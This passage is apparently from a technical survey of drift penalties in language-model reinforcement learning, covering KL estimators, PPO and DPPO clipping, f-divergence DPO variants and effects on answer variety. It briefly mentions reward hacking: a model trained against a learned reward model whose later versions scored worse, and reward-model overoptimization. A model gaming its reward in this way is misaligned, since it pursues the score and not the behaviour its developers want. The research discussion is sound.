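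Tang and Munos work out the gradient each estimator gives when used as a loss. The correct gradient is the average of log w · ∇log π over the model's own answers. Differentiating k1 gives only ∇log π, which averages to zero because probabilities sum to one, so k1 adds noise but no penalty. Differentiating k2 gives log w · ∇log π, which averages to the correct gradient even though k2 itself gives the wrong value for the divergence. Differentiating k3 gives (1 − 1/w) · ∇log π, which averages to the gradient of forward KL.

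The alternative is to subtract the estimate from the reward, so that the reinforcement learning algorithm accounts for the change in answers. This works for k1 but fails for k3.

| Estimator | Average value | Gradient as a loss | Gradient when subtracted from the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | Reverse KL | Zero | Reverse KL |
| k2 | Biased | Reverse KL | Not reverse KL |
| k3 | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Reverse KL minus forward KL |

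The last entry follows from an identity in *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025). For an unbiased estimator, the loss part and the reward part add up to the correct gradient. Since k3's loss part is the gradient of forward KL, its reward part must be the correct gradient minus that one. Using k3 as a penalty in the reward therefore encourages forward KL to grow, which pushes the tuned model to drop answers that the base gives.

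GRPO uses k3 as a loss, which is why Vojnovic and Yun found that its penalty acts as forward KL. Tang and Munos call the effect incidental. Multiplying the correction 1/w − 1 by any constant leaves the estimate unbiased but changes the strength of the penalty by the same factor, so a constant of zero removes the penalty entirely.

The difference matters most far from the base. For model B's promoted answer, the correct coefficient, log w, is 2.4, while k3's, 1 − 1/w, is 0.91 and can never exceed 1, however probable the answer becomes. For model A's dropped answer, the correct coefficient is −3.9 and k3's is −48. A developer who uses k3 to stop a model promoting new behaviour therefore gets a weaker penalty than the correct coefficient would give.

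Computing the loss token by token introduces another error, because each token affects all the text after it. The correct gradient weights each token by the log ratios of that token and every later one. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that a token-level loss uses only the token's own log ratio. Such a loss therefore does not discourage an opening word that is unremarkable itself but leads to text the base model would never produce.

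### What happened when people trained with them

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small maths model, on 7,300 problems with a strong penalty (β = 0.5). With k1 as a loss, the training curves were nearly identical to those of a run with no penalty, as the theory predicts. With k2 as a loss, the model stayed closer to the base than with k3, and its rewards and answer lengths fluctuated less.

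*A Comedy of Estimators* reports a broader comparison, with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on the MATH dataset at four penalty strengths from 0.05 to 1. Adding k1 to the loss made Llama's training unstable at every strength except 0.1. It made Qwen's training unstable at the higher strengths, and at every strength when each batch of answers was used for four updates. Subtracting k3 from the reward caused partial or complete collapse in both models at every strength.

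Two setups trained stably: k1 in the reward, which has the correct gradient, and k3 in the loss, which doesn't. At β = 0.05, k1 in the reward gave Qwen relative gains over k3 in the loss of 6% on maths tests and 19% on college science questions, which were outside the training subject. Llama's gains were 16% on maths and 4% on science. The correct gradient therefore helped both models, but there is no consistent sign that it helps more on unfamiliar tasks. Stronger penalties lowered scores for both.

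All these gradient results assume that the current model generated the answers. If an older copy generated them, each term needs reweighting. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* identifies a mistake in GRPO's weighting. The corrected method beat DAPO, a widely used training recipe with no KL penalty, by up to 6 percentage points on the AIME maths competitions. The method also clips differently and updates its reference model during training, so the gain can't be credited to the corrected KL term alone.

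### Total variation as a limit on each training step

Reinforcement learning also needs a more local limit on how far the model drifts from the version that wrote the answers it is training on. A system typically generates a batch of answers and then makes several updates from it, so the two versions soon differ. Their probabilities differ slightly even before the first update, because the generation and training software compute them differently from the same weights. If the gap grows too large, the updates become unreliable.

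The standard algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), handles this by clipping, as does GRPO. For each sampled token, PPO computes the ratio r = π/μ, where π is the token's probability under the model being trained and μ is its probability under the model that generated the batch. Once r leaves a range such as 0.8 to 1.2 in the direction the reward favours, the token stops contributing to the update.

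Qi and colleagues argue that PPO's clipping restrains the wrong tokens. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, its ratio r is 100 and PPO clips it, though only about 0.01 of probability has moved. If a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, r is 0.81 and PPO doesn't clip it, though 0.19 has moved. On average, |r − 1| is twice the total variation (TV) at that position, so PPO in effect limits a one-sample estimate of TV, and that estimate is very noisy for rare tokens.

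Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO) instead blocks an update only if it pushes the probability ratio r further from 1 and the divergence at that position already exceeds a threshold. Computing total variation (TV) over the whole vocabulary takes too much memory, so the simplest version merges all tokens except the sampled one and uses |π − μ| for the sampled token. This estimate never exceeds the true TV. Tracking the 20 most likely tokens as well made little difference to the results.

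Qi and colleagues prove two lower limits on how much an update improves the average reward, but these give weak support for the thresholds used in the experiments. Each limit is a first-order estimate of the gain minus an allowance for error. In the first, the allowance is 4ξ times the summed token TV, where ξ is the largest absolute reward. The estimated gain is at most 2ξ times the same sum, so this limit is never above zero and can't guarantee an improvement. In the second, the allowance is 2ξT(T − 1) times the square of the largest token TV, where T is the answer's length in tokens. By similar arithmetic, this limit can guarantee an improvement only if the largest token TV is below 1/(T − 1), which is about 0.001 for a 1,000-token answer, while the experiments used thresholds of 0.15 and 0.2.

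The case for DPPO therefore rests on its results, which are good. One test used 1,460 maths problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve, so a stable algorithm should approach a perfect score. DPPO did, while methods with no limit collapsed. At most 0.5% of updates caused the collapse, namely those that cut a token's probability by more than 0.5 because it appeared in a wrong answer. Blocking only these updates stabilized training. In five larger experiments, with models of 8 and 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster than GRPO and ended with higher scores.

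Clipping also slowed learning. The tokens it blocked most often included numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait" and "Since", which mark turns in an argument. Removing the clip for tokens with a probability below 0.1 made training noticeably faster.

TV is still not a good safety limit. With a threshold of 0.15, a token's probability can rise from 0.0001 to about 0.15 on a single batch, a 1,500-fold increase. That is useful if the token starts a good line of reasoning, but if it starts a dangerous answer, it is the same kind of drift as model B's.

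### Smoother limits, and a rival based on chi-squared

*Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) replaces DPPO's on–off rule with a gradual one. When an update moves a token's probability π away from μ, the new rule multiplies the token's gradient by 1 − |π − μ|/δ. This factor shrinks the gradient as |π − μ| approaches the threshold δ and reverses it beyond δ. Across six settings, the rule matched or beat the best accuracy of every alternative tested. With no limit, accuracy fell during training in three of the six, in one case from 0.25 to 0.17.

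The paper attributes the gains to gradient reversal pulling stray tokens back. But it reports a threshold of 12.5, and a probability can't change by more than 1. By the paper's formula, the multiplier then stays between 0.92 and 1.08, so the gradient never reverses. Unless the code scales δ differently, something else caused the improvement.

Ordinary KL and TV penalties did worse in the same experiments, so a measure that works well as a threshold can still work poorly as a penalty. Because TV's slope is constant, a TV penalty pushes a token that has barely moved as hard as one that has moved a long way.

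*Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization for Efficient LLM Fine-tuning* takes the opposite approach and puts a chi-squared limit on each step. It reports average gains of up to 17% over clipping methods, with about half as many generated answers. Yao and colleagues point out that such penalties can put unlimited weight on rare tokens, and tokens with a probability of 0.01 or less made up 7.8% of their samples. The squared-ratio penalty they tested was often unstable, particularly at low numerical precision. The two papers used different models and baselines, so the disagreement is unresolved.

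### Small steps can still lead far from the base

All of these methods limit drift from the model that generated the latest batch, but not from the base, because the model they measure from changes with every batch. Fifty batches that each raise a token's probability by a factor of 1.2 multiply it by about 9,100, enough to take it from 0.0001 to 0.91. With a TV threshold of 0.2, five batches could take a token's probability from near 0 to near 1.

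The direction of the steps matters as much as their number. Small KLs behave like squared distances, so a hundred steps of 0.00001 nats each add up to about 0.001 nats if their directions are unrelated, and about 0.1 nats if they all point the same way. A reward that consistently favours one behaviour tends to push the steps in the same direction.

Step limits slow the drift but don't cap it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton observed in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) that PPO's limit on each step made KL from the initial model grow much more slowly. Qi and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter chat model with DPPO against a learned reward model, and every step stayed within DPPO's limit. After 150 steps, the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of open-ended answers, had risen from 59% to 81%. By step 450 the reward had risen from 51 to 70, but they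 chose the earlier version because later ones did worse on AlpacaEval, which they attributed to reward hacking.

### Do developers still penalize drift from the base?

The first RLHF work on language models, in 2019, set a target for KL and adjusted β by up to 2% at each step to stay near it. According to Lambert's lecture, developers then moved to small fixed penalties and later, for many models trained on checkable tasks, to none. GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two large Chinese models, were trained without a KL penalty to a reference model. The final recipe in *Tmax* (2026), by Ivison, Yin and colleagues, which trains small models to do tasks in a computer terminal, also has no such penalty. Lambert, a co-author, says a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward.

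His reason is that agents fail differently. They work through 20 or more turns, often with answers from slightly outdated copies of the model, and the gap from the sampling model causes problems before the gap from the base does. In the terminal experiments, instability grew beyond 10 turns and was absent below 5. He adds that checkable rewards are much harder to overoptimize than learned ones, which is a reason to drop the penalty for maths and code but not for training on human preferences.

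Even on checkable tasks, the evidence is mixed. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training easily collapsed without the penalty, and a β of 0.0001 prevented this. *A Comedy of Estimators* found that a β of 0.005 steadied training when the answers came from copies of the model up to ten updates old. In both cases the penalty stabilized training, which a better step limit might do instead. Neither experiment tested whether the penalty preserved the base's behaviour.

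A team can drop the KL penalty and still measure drift. Lambert shows a run of OLMo-2-7B, an open model, with β set to zero and KL to the base still logged. Over about a million episodes, the reward climbs while KL rises and then fluctuates. But a team that trains without a reference model has to load the base separately to measure KL, or it won't know how far the model has drifted.

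## What does each measure do to the model when it is used as a penalty?

A team that keeps a drift penalty has to decide which measure to put in it. Training then maximizes

average reward under π − β · drift from π0

and each measure has its own best policy, the one training would reach if optimization were perfect.

### How to find the best policy

Take any f-divergence and move a small amount of probability, ε, from answer y to answer y′. The average reward rises by ε(r(y′) − r(y)), and the penalty rises by βε(f′(w(y′)) − f′(w(y))). So β f′(w) acts as a price for adding probability to an answer whose likelihood ratio is already w. At the best policy no such move pays, which means that reward minus price is the same for every answer that keeps any probability:

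r(y) − β f′(w(y)) = λ

λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. An answer can drop out completely only if f′(0) is finite. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, show that every strictly convex f has exactly one best policy, with a cut-off at zero when f′(0) is finite.

*Empirical Risk Minimization with f-Divergence Regularization* (Daunas, Esnaola and colleagues, 2026) proves that, when no answer's probability falls to zero, the best policy under a penalty is also the best under a drift budget, earning the most reward of any policy with the same drift or less.

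Solving the equation for each measure gives:

| Penalty | f′(w) | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | log w + 1 | w = exp(r/β)/Z |
| Forward KL | −1/w | w = β/(Λ − r), with Λ above the largest reward |
| Jeffreys | log w + 1 − 1/w | log w − 1/w = r/β + constant |
| Chi-squared | 2(w − 1) | w = 1 + (r − m)/(2β), or zero if that is negative |

The Jeffreys equation has no elementary solution, but a computer can solve it easily. In the chi-squared row, m is the base model's average reward as long as no answer's probability falls to zero. Daunas and colleagues give a chi-squared solution whose ratios average one half instead of one, so the probabilities don't sum to one. Doubling the regularization constant in the numerator fixes this.

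TV has a kink at w = 1, where the tuned and base probabilities are equal, so its effect has to be worked out directly. Each unit of probability moved to the best answer increases the penalty by β, however much has already moved. An answer therefore loses all its probability to the best answer if its reward is lower by more than β, and loses none if the gap is smaller. The base model's probability for the best answer doesn't affect which answers lose their probability.

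Wasserstein distance works in a similar way, except that the penalty for moving probability from answer y to answer y′ depends on the two answers. The probability on y goes to whichever y′ has the highest r(y′) − β c(y, y′), where β c(y, y′) is the penalty per unit of probability moved. That answer may be y itself. The probability goes to the highest-scoring answer only if that answer's score exceeds y's by more than the penalty for the move.

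### The same reward under different penalties

In the earlier prompt, the base gives the three answers probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. Suppose their rewards are 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and β is 0.1. The table shows the third answer's probability under the best policy. The last column repeats the calculation with a base probability of one in a million for the third answer.

| Penalty | Starting at 1% | Starting at 0.0001% |
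|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 3.5% | 0.00035% |
| Jeffreys | 28% | 0.0056% |
| Reverse KL | 60% | 0.015% |
| Forward KL | 80% | 80% |
| Total variation | 100% | 100% |
| Wasserstein (cost 1) | 100% | 100% |
| Maximum-ratio | 100% | 0.0001% |

Forward KL's row may look odd for a measure with a reputation for caution, because the penalty does little to discourage promoting an answer. Its marginal penalty, −β/w, rises by only β in total as w goes from 1 to infinity. It falls without limit as w approaches zero, so the penalty strongly discourages demoting the other answers almost to nothing. Together, those answers can keep at most β divided by the reward gap, which is 20% of the probability here, so the best answer gets at least 80% however rare it was in the base. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that the best policy under forward KL can even put probability on answers the base never gives.

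In practice, a model may not learn to favor a one-in-a-million answer. Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model generates, and the model seldom generates one that rare. But if it does and the answer is rewarded, a forward KL or TV penalty will do little to stop the model from favoring that answer.

Chi-squared is at the other extreme, since its marginal penalty grows linearly with w. With these rewards, the third answer's ratio can't exceed 3.5 under chi-squared, but under reverse KL it can reach 148 if the answer is rare enough.

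When the maximum ratio is the penalty, the model either promotes fully or stays at the base. The penalty is β times the logarithm of that ratio, so each further increase in the ratio adds less to the penalty than the last. If any promotion is worthwhile, full promotion is therefore best. With β at 0.1, full promotion from 1% adds 0.495 to the reward and 0.461 to the penalty. Raising β to 0.11 makes the penalty larger than the gain, so the model stays at the base.

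Training with a reverse KL penalty minimizes the reverse KL to a fixed target, but GX-Chen and colleagues prove that training with a forward KL penalty doesn't minimize the forward KL to any fixed target.

### β means something different for each measure

β multiplies quantities on different scales, so the table does not rank the measures by strictness. For small drift, Jeffreys is about twice reverse KL, so a fair comparison would halve β for Jeffreys. At β = 0.05, Jeffreys gives the third answer 77%, more than reverse KL does at β = 0.1.

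Even definitions of the same measure can differ in scale. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, define chi-squared with a factor of one half, so the same β of 0.1 gives 6% instead of 3.5%. An experiment that changes the divergence but keeps β fixed can therefore also change the strength of the penalty.

When there are only two reward levels, as with right and wrong answers to a maths problem, the choice of measure matters less than it seems. GX-Chen and colleagues note that answers with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities under either KL. The same is true for any strictly convex f, because equal rewards imply equal ratios of tuned to base probability. The measure therefore affects only how much probability the better group gets, and changing β can adjust that. Reverse KL with β = 0.083 gives exactly the policy that forward KL gives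 with β = 0.1, and reverse KL with β = 0.39 gives the chi-squared policy.

But this equivalence holds for one prompt at a time, and a training run uses a single β for many prompts. Suppose the run also includes an easier prompt with the same two rewards, where the base already gives the better answer half the time. Forward KL at β = 0.1 raises that to 91%, while the reverse KL penalty that matched it on the hard prompt raises it to 99.8%. Chi-squared at β = 0.1 raises it to 100%, while its reverse KL match raises it only to 78%. So with the chi-squared penalty, training barely changes the model on prompts where good answers are rare, but makes it always give the better answer where they are common.

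With three reward levels, the policies differ even on one prompt. Give the three answers rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, and choose β separately for each measure so that the third answer always ends at 30%:

| Penalty | β needed | Reward 0 (was 50%) | Reward 0.5 (was 49%) | Reward 1 (was 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.49 | 24% | 46% | 30% |
| Jeffreys | 0.12 | 14% | 56% | 30% |
| Reverse KL | 0.16 | 3% | 67% | 30% |
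| Chi-squared | 0.009 | 0% | 70% | 30% |

Forward KL keeps about half of the worst answer's probability, while chi-squared reduces it to zero. The values of β differ by a factor of 55. TV can't produce 30% except in an exact tie, because the model stays at the base when β is above 1, the worst answer's probability moves to the best answer when β is between 0.5 and 1, and all the probability moves there when β is below 0.5.

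### Turning a penalty into a preference loss

DPO relies on the best policy under reverse KL. Wang and colleagues extended it to other f-divergences and called the result f-DPO. The derivation starts from the condition above, rearranged to give the reward:

r(y) = β f′(w(y)) + λ

λ cancels from the Bradley–Terry formula just as Z does in ordinary DPO. That leaves a loss for each pair, with w₊ the ratio of the preferred answer and w₋ that of the rejected one:

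−log σ( β f′(w₊) − β f′(w₋) )

For reverse KL, this is the DPO loss. For forward KL, the expression inside σ is β(1/w₋ − 1/w₊). Raising the preferred answer's probability from its base value can add at most β to this expression, but lowering the rejected answer's probability can add any amount.

Wang and colleagues also give an earlier formula for the best policy, which multiplies the base by the inverse of f′ at r/β and then rescales. The formula is valid for reverse KL, but for forward KL with positive rewards it would make the best answer lose the most probability. This doesn't affect their loss, which they derive with an additive constant, as above.

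The derivation requires every answer to keep some probability. If an answer's probability falls to zero, the condition becomes an inequality, and the answer's reward can no longer be recovered from the policy. In the three-level example, chi-squared gives the worst answer zero probability whether its reward is 0 or −10. Wang and colleagues rule this out by requiring f′ to be invertible and undefined at zero. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) shows that for any smooth f, convex or not, the loss is valid if and only if f′(w) goes to −∞ as w goes to zero, provided that f′ has a limit there.

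Both KLs and Jeffreys pass this test. Chi-squared fails because f′(0) is −2. The formula still works for chi-squared if no answer's reward is more than 2β below the base's average, but with a small β some answers will be. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by adding a KL term. TV fails more badly because its f′ is constant on each side of w = 1, which makes the loss flat almost everywhere and leaves training without a gradient.

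### What happened when people trained with other penalties

Wang and colleagues compared f-DPO with PPO on film reviews, using GPT-2-large. f-DPO reached higher rewards for the same amount of drift. In a separate dialogue experiment, forward KL gave more varied answers than reverse KL, with some loss of accuracy. PPO was unstable when they subtracted a forward KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty from the reward, which they attribute to the wide range of values these penalties take.

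Their formula suggests another explanation. An f-divergence averages f(w) over the base model's answers, but their formula averages it over the tuned model's answers. For forward KL, f(w) is −log w, and averaging that over the tuned model's answers gives minus the reverse KL. If the code follows the formula, the penalty rewarded the model for drifting from its base.

They also prove that tuning can raise calibration error by at most 2√(2·KL), averaged over prompts. Calibration error can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative once KL reaches 0.125 nats, which is a small amount of drift for a whole answer. In their experiments, calibration error rose during training, but it rose less with a larger β.

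Pipano and colleagues used their weaker condition to build SquaredPO from the nonconvex f = ½(log w)². They used DPO and SquaredPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarize Reddit posts, and had GPT-4 compare each tuned model's summaries with the original model's. After one pass through the data, DPO won 52% of comparisons and SquaredPO won 51%. After four passes, DPO won only 35%, while SquaredPO still won 51%.

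That is good evidence of stability but weak evidence for the new divergence. Both methods used β = 0.01, which is a far stronger penalty in SquaredPO. To score the preferred answer one point above the rejected one, DPO has to separate their log ratios by 100, while SquaredPO can lower the rejected answer's log ratio by 3.4. DPO might have been just as stable with a larger β. SquaredPO's summaries were also hardly better than the original model's.

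The paper's theory also has a gap. DPO often lowers the probability of preferred answers along with rejected ones, and Pipano and colleagues argue that a loss can resist this only if its f is smallest at w = 1 or above. DPO's f = w log w is smallest at 0.37. But adding a multiple of (w − 1) to f changes neither the divergence nor the loss, and w log w − w + 1 is smallest at exactly 1. The same DPO loss therefore passes or fails the test depending on which f is used. The measured difference is still real. Of the preferred answers that lost probability in the first pass, 99.6% kept losing it in every later pass under DPO, compared with 4% under SquaredPO.

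### Group-based reinforcement learning

GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Two 2026 papers use other divergences in this kind of training, in different ways.

*f-GRPO & Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026) builds a family of losses from f-divergences between answers with above-average rewards and answers with below-average ones. These divergences don't measure drift from the base. The two groups have no answers in common, so any f-divergence between them is at its maximum no matter how far the model has moved. In the idealized limit, with the recommended settings, training ends with all the probability on the highest-scoring answers.

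On maths, the six new losses had a better average rank than GRPO in 30 of 36 comparisons, across two model sizes and three training sets. The gains were small, and no divergence was consistently best. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on one of the harder sets, GRPO scored 60.6% on MATH500 and the new losses scored between 61.2% and 61.9%. On the 2024 AIME competition, five of the six did worse than GRPO.

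Haldar and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model for safety, using a learned reward model. An automated attack succeeded 62% of the time against the GRPO version. Mixing f-GRPO with a loss on preference pairs lowered the rate to 0% to 20%, depending on the divergence. With the preference loss alone, the rate was 0% to 22%, so most of the improvement seems to come from the preference data.

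Yuan, Khandoga and Sankarapu (2026), in *Beyond KL Divergence*, do change the drift penalty. They use Bregman divergences, which take a convex function φ of the whole distribution and measure how far φ at π lies above its tangent at π0:

φ(π) − φ(π0) − ∇φ(π0) · (π − π0)

This is reverse KL when φ = Σ π log π, and half the squared distance, ½ Σ (π − π0)², when φ = ½ Σ π². The squared distance depends on the differences between probabilities rather than their ratios, so the best policy under this penalty adds to each base probability instead of multiplying it. In the original example with β = 0.1, the best policy gives the third answer 100%, as it does under TV.

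Yuan and colleagues applied the penalty token by token while tuning Qwen3-1.7B. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the model averaged 86.7% over three runs with squared distance and 81.2% with KL, compared with 77.7% before tuning. The two penalties differed less on programming tests. On MBPP, the model scored 60.2% with squared distance and 59.8% with KL, and on HumanEval, which it hadn't been trained for, it scored 62.1% with both. With penalties defined by a small neural network, it reached about 85% on GSM8K.

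The maths gain is large, but its cause is unclear. The neural penalties may have helped mainly because they were weaker. Their coefficient was 0.0001, compared with 0.01 for the KL penalty, and a change in a rare token barely affects squared distance. The main comparison has no run without a penalty to test this explanation.

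## Does forward KL preserve variety that reverse KL destroys?

With a drift penalty, the variety of a tuned model's answers depends more on β, the rewards and the base model than on the direction of the KL. People who replace reverse KL with another penalty often do so to preserve variety, and forward KL seems the obvious choice because textbooks call it mass-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking. That description holds for fitting a simple curve to a complicated target, which is a different problem from penalizing drift.

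### Where the textbook claim comes from

The standard illustration fits a single bell curve to a target with two peaks, such as an equal mixture of two bell curves centred at −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. Reverse KL averages over the fitted curve, so it is large if the curve puts probability between the peaks, where the target has almost none. In this example, the best fit covers only one peak and has a reverse KL of about 0.69 nats.

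Forward KL averages over the target, so it is large if the curve misses a peak. The best fit matches the target's mean of 0 and standard deviation of 3.2. It covers both peaks but is highest at 0, where its density is 28 times the target's. If the peaks are two good answers, most outputs between them may be nonsense.

Both results occur because a bell curve has only one peak. GX-Chen and colleagues repeated the exercise with a model that could set the probability of every outcome separately, and minimizing either KL recovered both peaks. Each KL is zero only when the two distributions match, so if the model can match the target, both directions have the same solution. A language model can give high probability to many different answers to the same prompt, so it is more like the flexible model than the bell curve.

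### What a penalty does to variety

With a drift penalty, changing the divergence also changes the target. Under reverse KL, the best policy satisfies

log(π\*(y₁)/π\*(y₂)) = log(π0(y₁)/π0(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β

for any two answers. GX-Chen and colleagues use this to work out when the best policy is varied at all. Suppose the base gives two answers the same probability and their rewards differ by 0.1. At β = 0.001, a common setting, the better answer ends up e¹⁰⁰ times as likely as the other, which they give as 2.6 × 10⁴³. A model that optimizes this objective perfectly has no variety left, except among answers whose rewards are almost identical.

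Answers with equal rewards keep the same relative probability as in the base model. In one simulation, a correct answer that began 15 times as likely as another correct answer was still 15 times as likely after training. Lowering β therefore doesn't help a rare correct answer catch up with a common one.

If the rarer answer has the higher reward, the two answers end up equally likely at exactly one value of β. In another simulation, the rewards were 0.75 and 1, and the base's log probabilities were −4.05 and −5.95. That value is therefore 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. As expected, the more likely answer switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. By the formula, at β = 0.01 the rarer answer would be about ten billion times as likely as the other.

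Forward KL leaves more probability on lower-reward answers than reverse KL does. In the example with a reward gap of 0.1 and β = 0.001, the better answer ends up 200 times as likely as the other, compared with 10⁴³ times under reverse KL. More generally, the formula for the best policy under forward KL implies that an answer whose reward is g below the best keeps between β/(g + β) and β/g of its base probability, while under reverse KL its probability shrinks exponentially in g/β. But even under forward KL, the lower-reward answer in the example above falls from 50% to 0.5%. Among answers with equal reward, both penalties preserve the base model's relative probabilities.

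*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* is a title that describes training with unequal rewards better than training with equal ones. When every correct answer earns the same reward, the best policy keeps exactly the base's variety among correct answers. If the base strongly favours one of them, so will the tuned model, but the penalty hasn't removed any variety.

### Correcting the reward instead

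GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the reward and leaving the penalty alone. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), picks out the answers in a batch whose reward exceeds a threshold and finds the one, z, that the base makes most likely. It then replaces the reward of every good answer y with

r(z) + β(log π0(z) − log π0(y))

A good answer gets a larger bonus the rarer it is under the base. With this bonus, π0(y) cancels in the optimal policy for reverse KL, so all the good answers get the same probability.

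One test of MARA trained Qwen2.5-3B to write either 1 or 2 in a fixed format, with both answers counted as right. With an ordinary penalty, all but one run ended up with a single answer, usually 1, which the base already favoured. With MARA, many runs gave the two answers about equally often and still earned nearly the full reward. In theory, equal rewards should have preserved the base's ratio of 1s to 2s in the ordinary runs. They lost more variety than that, so something in the training process, and not just the target, must have caused the collapse.

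On creative chat prompts, the results were positive but less clear. The base, Qwen3-1.7B, gave an average of 4.01 distinct kinds of answer and GRPO gave 3.96, so GRPO lost little variety by this measure. MARA gave 4.14 with reverse KL and 4.62 with forward KL, with standard errors of about 0.25. Both versions also scored higher than GRPO on a reward model not used in training. But a measure of how much the answers differed in meaning fell from 0.22 to about 0.19 with every method, including MARA. In drug design, MARA found 4% to 12% more distinct high-scoring molecules than the standard algorithm, but it didn't consistently find more structurally different groups.

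MARA gets variety by moving the tuned model further from its base. Suppose that, on the three-answer prompt, a reward model wrongly gives the bad third answer the same score as the other two. An ordinary penalty leaves the tuned model at the base. MARA's target gives each answer a third of the probability, which raises the bad answer from 1% to 33%, and the reverse KL is 0.91 nats.

### Large reward gaps overwhelm any fixed penalty

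Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove a related result about strategies, defined as groups of answers whose probabilities training updates raise or lower together. With a fixed KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty, the best policy puts almost all its probability on one strategy once the reward gap between the best strategy and the next is large enough relative to β.

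The required reward gap depends heavily on the divergence. Suppose the base uses four strategies equally often and one has a higher reward than the other three. Under reverse KL, the tuned model uses that strategy 99% of the time when the gap is 5.7β. Under forward KL, the gap must be 75β. Under Jensen–Shannon, it must be 2.1β, or 8.2β after scaling the penalty to match KL for small drift. As a penalty against a large reward gap, Jensen–Shannon therefore behaves much more like reverse KL than forward KL, although researchers often group it with forward KL as mass-covering.

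The theorem also assumes that each strategy has a single reward. Suppose a model uses two methods equally often, and one succeeds 90% of the time and the other 80%. If training can only shift probability between the methods, the 0.1 gap in reward eliminates the weaker one at β = 0.001. If training can also favour the correct solutions within each method, the best policy uses the two methods in a ratio of about 9 to 8, because all correct solutions earn the same reward. Whether a penalty preserves both methods therefore depends on how finely training can separate correct solutions from incorrect ones.

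In Huang and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on the 2026 AIME competition eventually collapsed under all five standard recipes, including GRPO with a KL penalty and GRPO with a Jensen–Shannon penalty. Neither penalty helped consistently. On the 2025 competition, the Jensen–Shannon penalty raised Qwen3-4B's score from 40.0% to 43.3% but lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's from 13.3% to 6.4%.

The paper's own method, Mesh Learning, prompts the model with four solution methods for each problem and penalizes any method whose probability grows faster than the others'. It raised Qwen3-4B's score on the 2026 competition from 43.3% to 56.7%. Adding the prompts to GRPO without the penalty did not change its score on that competition. The penalty directly protects the mix of methods while letting the wording of the solutions change.

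### When the model can't match its target

The argument that either KL will recover both peaks depends on the model being able to represent the target. Dymetman (2026) examines what happens when it can't in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. With right-or-wrong rewards and a reverse KL penalty, the target approaches the "filtered model" as β falls to zero. The filtered model is the base model with its wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up. Of all the policies that are always correct, it has the smallest reverse KL from the base.

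A language model may be unable to match the filtered model, because the right probability for an early token depends on how many of its continuations are correct. Memorizing one correct answer is much easier. When β is small, a slight gain in accuracy outweighs a large loss of variety, so Dymetman predicts, qualitatively and without proof, that training will move toward a few memorized answers.

His demonstration uses sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, that count as correct if the first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 sequences are correct, and the base produces one of them about 35% of the time. The tuned model chooses its last token based only on the middle one, without access to the first. Training put 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222 at β = 0.2, and 97% on 000 alone at β = 0.1.

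The model's limits explain only part of this. A model of this kind that is always correct can use at most three sequences, because the middle token determines the last and therefore the first. It could use all three by always beginning and ending with 0 and varying the middle token, which would be just as accurate as using one and closer to the base. The drop from three sequences to one is therefore a failure of optimization. Dymetman reports that a model that could represent the filtered model exactly also collapsed at small β, though much less when training started from a solution for a larger β.

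Fitting the same limited model to the filtered model by forward KL avoids the collapse, but the result is correct only 39% of the time, barely more often than the base. It resembles the wide bell curve, which covers both peaks and everything between them. Dymetman cites experiments in which Kruszewski and colleagues (2026) found the same trade-off in language models. Divergences closer to forward KL gave more variety and less precision.

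### Jeffreys as a compromise

If one direction gives too little variety and the other too little accuracy, an obvious idea is to combine them. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) did this in *BOND* with a weighted Jeffreys divergence. They wanted to match best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers from the base and keeps the one with the highest reward. Best-of-N works well but takes N times the computation at every use, so they trained a model to produce similar answers in one try.

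"BOND: Aligning LLMs with Best-of-N Distillation" trained a summarization model to imitate best-of-8 sampling with forward KL, reverse KL, and an equal mixture of the two. The mixture reduced both the forward and reverse KL to the best-of-8 distribution. It also raised rewards about as much as reverse KL did, and more than forward KL. Google then used a version of the method to train several open models, including Gemma 1.1.

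This is good evidence that Jeffreys works for fitting a model to a target, but not about how well it measures drift. If no two sampled answers tie, a model that perfectly imitates best-of-8 has a Jeffreys divergence of zero from its target and 6.1 nats from the base. The version used for Gemma 1.1 limited drift with a separate KL penalty, measured from a moving average of the model's recent weights.

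### Experiments that favour forward KL

In the 2023 f-DPO experiments described earlier, forward KL gave more varied dialogue than reverse KL. The loss functions suggest that this is because forward KL removes less of what people rejected. Suppose β is 0.1 and the preferred answer stays at its base probability. To score that answer one point above the rejected one, the reverse KL version has to cut the rejected answer to 1/22,000 of its base probability, but the forward KL version only to 1/11.

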